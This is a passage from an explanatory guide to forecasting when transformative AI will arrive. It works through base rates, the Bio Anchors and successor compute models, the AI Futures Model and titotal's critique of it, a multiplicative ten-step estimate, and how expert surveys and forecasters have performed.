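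Davidson accepted that this makes the method useless for some questions. It would be silly to apply it to the next iPhone once the release date is public, or to a quantity that grows at a steady, measurable rate, such as the number of transistors on a chip. He thought AGI was different because people disagree about how much of the work is done. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the resources going into AI and on whether AGI existed yet. The probability that person should assign to AGI is a starting point, which everyone else can then adjust for the rest of the evidence.

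To move from 3.4% to 40%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 19 times as likely if TAI arrives before 2040 as if it doesn't. That factor is the ratio between the odds, which are 13 to 369 for 3.4% and 2 to 3 for 40%. Starting from Laplace's 15.5%, the factor is only 3.6, and starting from p = 1/1000, it is 55. (Averaging the base rate with other estimates, instead of updating it, would give a different result.) Evidence with a factor of 19 is strong, but not unusually so. A positive medical test has that strength if the test detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people.

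This is a good reply as long as the forecaster keeps the two stages apart, which is difficult in practice. Someone who chose a high p because recent chatbots impressed them can't count the chatbots again as evidence. It is also not obvious in advance whether visible progress will raise or lower the probability. In 2021 Davidson thought it should lower the near-term probability, because AI systems were still far from being able to run a company or do scientific research. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were drawing the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence.

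A related complaint is that the formula makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI, although nobody could have completed the necessary steps by then. Davidson tried versions in which several independent parts must all succeed, keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. For p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. These versions don't specify how many parts are still missing, which greatly affects the result. With Laplace's p = 1/2, the chance by 2036 was 20% if one part remained unsolved after 64 years, and 0.8% if three did.

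### Is the claim too extraordinary?

Some people object that TAI within a few decades is too wild an idea for ordinary evidence to support. Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, first reacted the same way but changed his mind. In 2021 he put the probability of TAI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He suggested that such reactions usually rest on a simple comparison that makes a claim look unlikely. For example, most startups don't become the next Google, so a founder who predicts this for their own has to explain what makes it different.

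Karnofsky had argued that this century could be the most important in history, and the least favorable comparison he considered was with other centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replied that the centuries are not alike, since the world economy has grown more in the last two than in all the others combined. He estimated that this still left a starting probability of about one in 1,000, roughly a hundredth of the one he was defending.

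That is a heavy burden, but most of it does not fall on the claim that TAI will arrive. Karnofsky's claim about the century required TAI to arrive, then to end humanity's role as the main force in world events, and then to lead to a civilisation that could last for billions of years. He gave the last two steps at least a 50% chance each. Someone can doubt both and still expect TAI before 2040.

Davidson's estimates of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100 are a fairer comparison because they concern nearly the same event. Karnofsky called them lower than his own "but not much lower", which is true only of the 2036 estimate. Moving from 13% to 50%, or from 20% to two-thirds, takes evidence that favours TAI by a factor of seven or eight. Davidson's report also came from Karnofsky's own organisation, as Karnofsky pointed out.

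The sceptic has a better argument from economic history. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI that automated science might raise this to 100% or more, far above anything in that period. Karnofsky answered that growth had mostly been speeding up over the longer run, and that one projection of this pattern reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He had limited trust in the projection, and said the steady growth of recent times made him especially doubtful about TAI by 2036. This matters for a 2040 deadline because even the projection he cited reaches explosive growth only after that date.

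The history of exaggerated AI forecasts is weaker evidence. According to a review that Karnofsky cites, expectations of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks, so there was no long series of false alarms about TAI. The base rate also partly accounts for the failed predictions already, because its 70 years include the years in which they failed. They can still be a reason to trust enthusiastic forecasters less.

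A sceptic could reject Davidson's adjustments and keep the raw rate of one transformation per 5,000 years. That gives a probability of about 0.26% before 2040, and raising it to 40% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 260. But the sceptic would then have to treat the next 13 years as no more likely to bring a transformation than 13 years picked at random since the invention of farming.

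## Read a timelines model and find what its answer depends on

Unlike a base rate, a timelines model takes some account of how far AI has already come. It combines a measurement of current AI with an assumption about how fast that measurement will grow, and calculates when it will reach the level the milestone needs.

A wrong growth rate caused most of the error in the most influential timelines model of the early 2020s, even though the needed level looks like the weaker assumption. Nobody can measure what TAI takes, because nobody has built it.

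### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, or Bio Anchors, gave a median date of about 2050 for TAI. It came out in 2020 and its dates are now history. Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022, and by 2026 most forecasts ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to a post-mortem, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Researchers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication. OpenAI used about 10²³ of them to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. Cotra based her estimate for TAI on biological "anchors". Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another was all the computation that animal brains have performed over evolutionary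 history. She combined the anchors in a weighted average.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford, which depends on how much they spend and how much computation each dollar buys. Better algorithms let them do more with the same hardware, so she multiplied the physical computation by the gain from algorithms to get effective compute. In an example from Open Philanthropy's summary of a later model, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

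TAI arrives in the model when affordable effective compute reaches the requirement. If effective compute is C today and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a requirement of R after

log(R/C) / log(g) years.

In 2020 the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of 10¹². Here is how long it takes to close at three constant growth rates:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
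|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth, and Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold growth. (The post also uses 3.6 for a different quantity, the measured growth in physical computation alone.) John Crox, who reran a successor to Cotra's model in 2025, put the successor's original growth rate at about 2.5-fold. In this simplified calculation, a 2.5-fold rate reproduces Cotra's 2050, although her own calculation was more detailed.

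Most of the error came from the forecast for algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2019 system needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 system to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed had therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the figure, partly because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition but could not yet do that for TAI.

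Cotra's reasoning was sensible but moved the estimate the wrong way. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the task, and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

The biological comparisons drew far more criticism at the time, but they mattered less. In the formula, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about one year at the measured growth rate, and by less than two years if growth is 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model's dates barely change if one removes every anchor except the most plausible, a human brain that plans over hours or days.

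Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. Cotra did this informally, by discussing which inputs mattered most and letting readers change them. The blogger nostalgebraist also saw that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, and mentioned algorithmic progress only in passing.

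Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research found that the model had looked too certain partly because Cotra used single values, rather than ranges, for the growth in algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates a higher probability, even if her central guess had stayed wrong.

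### Davidson's successor model

Tom Davidson, who also built the base rates described earlier, published a successor to Bio Anchors in 2023. It kept the effective-compute requirement and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest. Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do all economic tasks would need a million times more effective compute than AI able to do 1% of them. Effective compute grows faster as AI crosses this gap, because AI does more of the research and investors spend more. With Davidson's inputs, the model gave a date of about 2040.

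Crox's rerun changed two inputs to Davidson's model and moved full automation from 2040 to about 2030. Using the measured growth rates moved it to late 2034. The rest of the change, which Astral Codex Ten also credits to better measurements, came from a new estimate of how much effective compute full automation requires. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Since Davidson's model ties each level of automation to an amount of effective compute, this meant that full automation needed about 1/5,000 of the amount Davidson had assumed.

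With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and averaged over faster and slower scenarios, which moved the date to about 2030. The growth rates come from data, but the 2.5% is a judgment that Crox admitted was hard to support with evidence, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. A reader who accepts only the update to the growth rates would get 2034 from this model.

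Anyone running the model today would need to update the inputs again. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Crox had assumed growth of about 2.5-fold in spending on training and expected that growth to slow. The figures are not quite comparable, because companies also buy computation to serve customers, but nothing in them suggests that the slowdown has begun.

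### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its current model in December 2025 and has revised it several times. The model estimates the requirement from trends in what AI can do instead of from comparisons with the brain. In the first of its three stages, AI takes over coding at a leading company, at which point it is called the Automated Coder. It then improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, until it is a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI does all the research on improving AI.

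A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times, each time drawing new inputs from probability distributions. The spread of dates can show possibilities that a single run with median inputs would miss. In the December version, the median inputs implied that if only research taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the runs the doublings got faster, which can lead to explosive progress.

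The date of the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute it requires. By August 2026 the model had three ways to estimate that amount.

The original method uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The modellers extend the trend until it reaches the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows what that horizon is. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or it would have to be 100 years. The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo assumed that each doubling would be easier than the last, and switching to ordinary exponential growth moved the Automated Coder's predicted arrival five years later, to 2034. With exponential growth and a doubling every four months, which seemed to be the recent pace, the predicted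 arrival was 2030.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and reduced the required horizon from three years to one. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. He made it because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

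A second method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The modellers extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

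Lifland and colleagues prefer the third method, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak support for the date, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all use the same projection of effective compute.

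### Working the uplift model by hand

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. It assumes that (uplift − 1), the part of the speed-up that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is U now, an Automated Coder needs an uplift of A, and the doubling time is d months, the wait is

d × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 today, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The quantity (uplift − 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. These are the dates for other starting uplifts and doubling times, with the requirement still at 20:

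| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 | July 2032 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time. The requirement matters much less. With a five-month doubling time, raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, and even raising it to 100 adds only a year. The starting uplift matters most when it is close to 1. Going from 1.04 to 1.2 multiplies (uplift − 1) by five, which brings the date forward by almost a year at the same doubling time.

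The evidence for the two important inputs is thin. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually far above the trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

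Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The authors point out that a constant bias would not affect the doubling time, which is true if staff always overstate (uplift − 1) by the same proportion. If that proportion grew over those seven months, the true doubling time is longer than the estimate.

Starting from an uplift of 2, the model predicts an Automated Coder after 2040 only if (uplift − 1) takes 38 months or more to double. Someone who doubts that one will arrive by 2040 therefore has little reason to argue about whether the doubling time is four months or eight. They need a reason to think that the trend will stop, which this simple model doesn't allow for.

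### What titotal found in the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Model replaced an earlier model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The earlier model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, which is a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Soon after its release, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published a long critique.

The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave about a 40% probability. It started with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

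4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. One reader ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The 10% figure had a large effect on the result, but it was a fixed value, as algorithmic progress had been in Bio Anchors.

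Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 available data points. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months, so the data could not show which curve was right.

Titotal found other problems by comparing the model with its description. When run backwards to 2022, the model implied that AI had since sped up research by far more than the 3–30% that one of the forecasters believed. The description included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. The team had also shared a graph as the model's prediction, though it did not come from the model.

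Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve, and said that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They still argued that accelerating growth was plausible and that it was legitimate to use judgment to set inputs that nobody can measure. They also argued that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that an imperfect model was worth publishing if no one had a better one.

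The AI 2027 forecasters first wrote that titotal's critique would not move their median much, then added that it might. AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* later acknowledged "a few outright errors". Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the time between the model's publication and the median date.

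The replacement model moved the date again, putting the superhuman coder about five years later than the old model did when the AI Futures Project compared single runs with median inputs. Revised estimates of the inputs that govern time horizons accounted for about one year. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, as did including the computation needed for experiments. The other two years came from a smaller projected speed-up from AI before it could fully automate coding. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that doubling the speed of research would always double the speed of progress, even as good ideas became harder to find.

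Titotal's objections to the curve are still correct, even though the speed of AI progress surprised Lifland and colleagues in November 2026 and led them to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A faulty model can give a date that turns out about right. Lifland and colleagues have the better case on the value of publishing, since titotal could find the errors only because the code was public. Lifland also agreed that setting so many inputs by intuition was a reason to distrust the forecast.

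### Multiplying ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took a very different approach in 2023. They listed ten things that would have to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, which is a higher standard than TAI.

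| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it in time | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
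| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, and no single step explains why it is so low. If the least likely step, running costs, were certain, the product would still be only 2.5%. AI has advanced a lot since 2023, so a reader might now raise the first three probabilities. But even if all three were 100%, the product would be only 10.4%.

Multiplying many probabilities together quickly gives a small number. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. To get above 50%, the average step needs a probability of more than 93%, and people are often reluctant to go that high on anything uncertain. Someone who puts 85% on each of ten steps that should be at 95% gets 20% instead of 60%.

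Making the probabilities truly conditional is also hard. Suppose there are five steps, and AI progress is equally likely to be easy, in which case each step has a 90% chance, or hard, in which case each has a 10% chance. Any step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The actual chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because success at the early steps is strong evidence that progress is easy. Someone estimating the later steps has to imagine that the earlier ones have already succeeded, and then raise the probabilities enough to reflect that.

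Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had allowed for this problem, for example by assuming that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought their method had a deeper flaw, because it treated each obstacle as if it could block success on its own. Very efficient algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and very capable AI can make up for worse robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 when the right answer is 1 in 2.

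Sanders replied that the 70% for war was the chance that war would not delay AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of avoiding war. Christiano answered that war was then a reason to expect a later date, and that the list should also include reasons to expect an earlier one. Sanders suggested that they mainly disagreed about how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed.

Christiano's objection is convincing for chips, robots and running costs, where strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. It is less convincing for regulation, because a ban applies no matter how efficient the technology is.

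Multiplying probabilities works well when there are few steps, each step is necessary, and each estimate fully accounts for the success of the steps before it. The earlier conversion from AGI to TAI had only two factors, and it added a separate term for TAI that arrives by another route. A product can even be too high if the list leaves out a necessary step.

Listing the ways something could happen has the opposite bias, toward estimates that are too high. Five independent routes to TAI with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If the same obstacle would block all five, the chance could be as low as 20%.

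### Questions to ask of any model

The most useful thing to learn about a timelines model is which input changes its answer most. A small invented model for the running example shows how. Suppose TAI needs 10⁶ times the effective compute available at the end of 2026, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. Effective compute then meets the requirement after 12 years, at the end of 2038, so with these fixed values the model gives a definite yes for arrival before 2040.

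Now give each input three equally likely values. The gap could be four, six or eight orders of magnitude, and growth could be a quarter, a half or one order of magnitude a year. Over the 13 years to the end of 2039, effective compute grows by 3.25, 6.5 or 13 orders of magnitude:

| Yearly growth, in orders of magnitude | Gap of 4 | Gap of 6 | Gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | No | No |
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
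| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the nine combinations meet the deadline, so the answer changes from a plain yes to a 56% probability. Knowing the growth rate would move this probability to 0%, 67% or 100%, while knowing the gap would leave it between 33% and 67%. A week of work on the model would therefore be better spent on the growth rate.

The next question is where the important input came from. A measured trend deserves more trust than a guess, but it matters what the modeller measured and how they adjusted it. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a real study, but the study was about image recognition. An input is also more trustworthy if the modeller chose it before seeing the answer. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

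A model gives zero probability to anything its structure excludes, whatever inputs you choose. Davidson's model assumes that AGI will come from scaling up and improving current methods, so it cannot represent a wholly new approach. In the simple uplift model, progress cannot level off. The invented model holds growth constant, so it leaves out both a war that stops chip production and AI that speeds up its own development. It also gives the date when sufficiently powerful AI becomes affordable, which could be years before that AI changes the world. The running example uses a model output of 56%, before any correction for these omissions.

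## Judge surveys and forecasters by what they were asked and how they have done

People answering a survey can allow for things they know about that a timelines model leaves out, such as wars, new laws and the model's own faults, so it makes sense to ask them too. But few have worked out an answer beforehand, so a small change in the question can move the result by decades.

### Tasks and occupations, years and probabilities

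The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. Those forecasts are now old, but they still show clearly how the wording of a question affects the answers.

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is the HLMI milestone. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the dates at which the combined forecasts reached 50% have always been far apart:

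| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects that many respondents formed their view on the spot. They were experts in fields such as computer vision or robot arms, and may never have considered the question in those terms.

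The surveys also asked for answers in two formats. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability for set dates, such as 20 years ahead. For tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians that come closest to a forecast for 2043, 20 years after the survey:

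| | Respondents who gave a year | Respondents who gave a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% by 2043 | 30% by 2043 |
| Every occupation | 10% by 2063 | 2% by 2043 |

A journalist could have reported that AI researchers put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 50%, 30% or 2%, and had data to support each figure.

A better sample would not have solved this. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract people with strong views, paid respondents, and got a 15% response rate. Some groups, such as women and people who had studied in Asia, were less likely to reply, but the team found little sign of large bias. With 2,778 respondents, the statistical uncertainty about the average answer is tiny compared with the 69-year gap between two wordings.

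The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski merged the two wordings and used medians instead, which moved the 50% date to 2073. Adamczewski had little confidence that medians were better than averages, but was more confident that reports should show how much the experts disagreed. The middle half of their probabilities for automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski also found that others had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the much later date for occupations.

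Grace and colleagues' curves give 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047 for tasks, and 10% by 2037 and 20% by 2051 for occupations. A straight line between each pair of points gives about 35% for tasks and 11% for occupations by the end of 2039, the running example's deadline.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the shift towards earlier dates is robust, while the exact dates depend heavily on definitions and methods.

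AI Impacts ran its newest survey, of more than 1,000 researchers, in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. All the survey's forecasts were made without knowledge of the last two years of progress, and the median date for this question seems to have been about 28 years too late.

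### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The running example takes its survey figure from a more recent source, the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The panel's experts are AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and the public answer the same questions. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament, or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. They earned those records mostly on questions about geopolitics.

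Panelists first gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

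The 2050 date in headlines about this survey leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance lowers the probability to about 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050 and 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by the end of 2039, so 2050 is not the date by which the median expert thinks AGI is as likely as not.

For a single person this multiplication is exact. For a group it is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not be the expert with the median answer to the other. Here are two invented panels of three experts. In both, the median probability before 2100 is 80% and the median chance by 2039, if AGI comes, is 25%:

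| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% × 25% = 15% | 60% × 40% = 24% |
| Second expert | 80% × 40% = 32% | 80% × 10% = 8% |
| Third expert | 95% × 10% = 9.5% | 95% × 25% = 23.75% |
| Median result | 15% | 24% |

To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers and take the median of the products. Without the individual answers, 20% is a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be off by a few percentage points.

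The 20% is also only a proxy for the probability of TAI, since the question is about whether a panel will vote that AGI exists. It is too high if AGI takes years to change the world, and too low if AI transforms the economy while most panelists still deny that it is AGI.

On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be as important by 2040 as agriculture or the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. This question is closer to TAI than the AGI question is, but a few very high answers can pull up an average, and it is hard to know what evidence in 2040 would put AI on the same level as agriculture. The running example uses 20%, partly because the AGI question has a stricter definition. Someone who cares more about a close match to TAI could defend 35%.

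The panel's views move slowly. The institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both this wave and the first one, nine months earlier. On the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance, the average expert forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

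AI was catching up with the panel's short-range forecasts. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that reliability. The 20% figure is now seven months old, and a panel asked again in December might well give a higher one.

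### Shares reported as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's first results in November 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently finds new cures for cancer.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the survey question, which began "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" and offered slow, moderate and rapid progress as options. The experts were predicting what percentage of panelists would pick each option as the best match, rather than giving a probability for it.

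A predicted share of votes is not a probability, as elections show. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In the panel's case, an answer of 23% could come from people with very different beliefs. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects half the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expected share is

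0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 20% = 23%.

Another expert thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, but trusts the panel to recognise it. This expert expects 65% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and only 5% otherwise. The expected share is again 23%, although this expert thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the previous expert does.

One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. The author argued that the institute can score predictions of the panel's later opinion and reward accurate ones, and that a panel's collective judgment is a reasonable substitute for the truth. Those are good reasons for asking the question, but they don't make the answers probabilities. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

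The post's author also thought that calling the slowest scenario "slow" would push respondents towards faster forecasts. In that scenario, AI can already do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The report's author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. No one can tell how large the effect was without trying other wordings on a similar group, but it might be large. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events.

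For the AGI question in the eighth wave, respondents gave the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, so the 80% is a real probability rather than a vote share. Readers still have to decide how far to trust the panel to recognise AGI.

### Forecasts from 2022 against the results

Even a clear answer to a well-written question may come from someone who is bad at forecasting AI. The most thorough test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to AI results that occurred by mid-2025:

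| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off every time. The experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so a forecaster who missed it would be wrong four times for one reason. An observer who had trusted the groups equally should therefore now favour the experts on AI by a factor that is probably closer to the three or so that a single result would justify.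 Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, which would be appropriate only if the results were independent.

The experts' lead may also come from a tendency to expect more progress in their own subject. On climate technology, the same tendency made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

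Across all 38 resolved questions, two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over an individual forecast, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

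### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a survey for 2025 that had a very different result. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of its 421 participants with what happened by the end of the year:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
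| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

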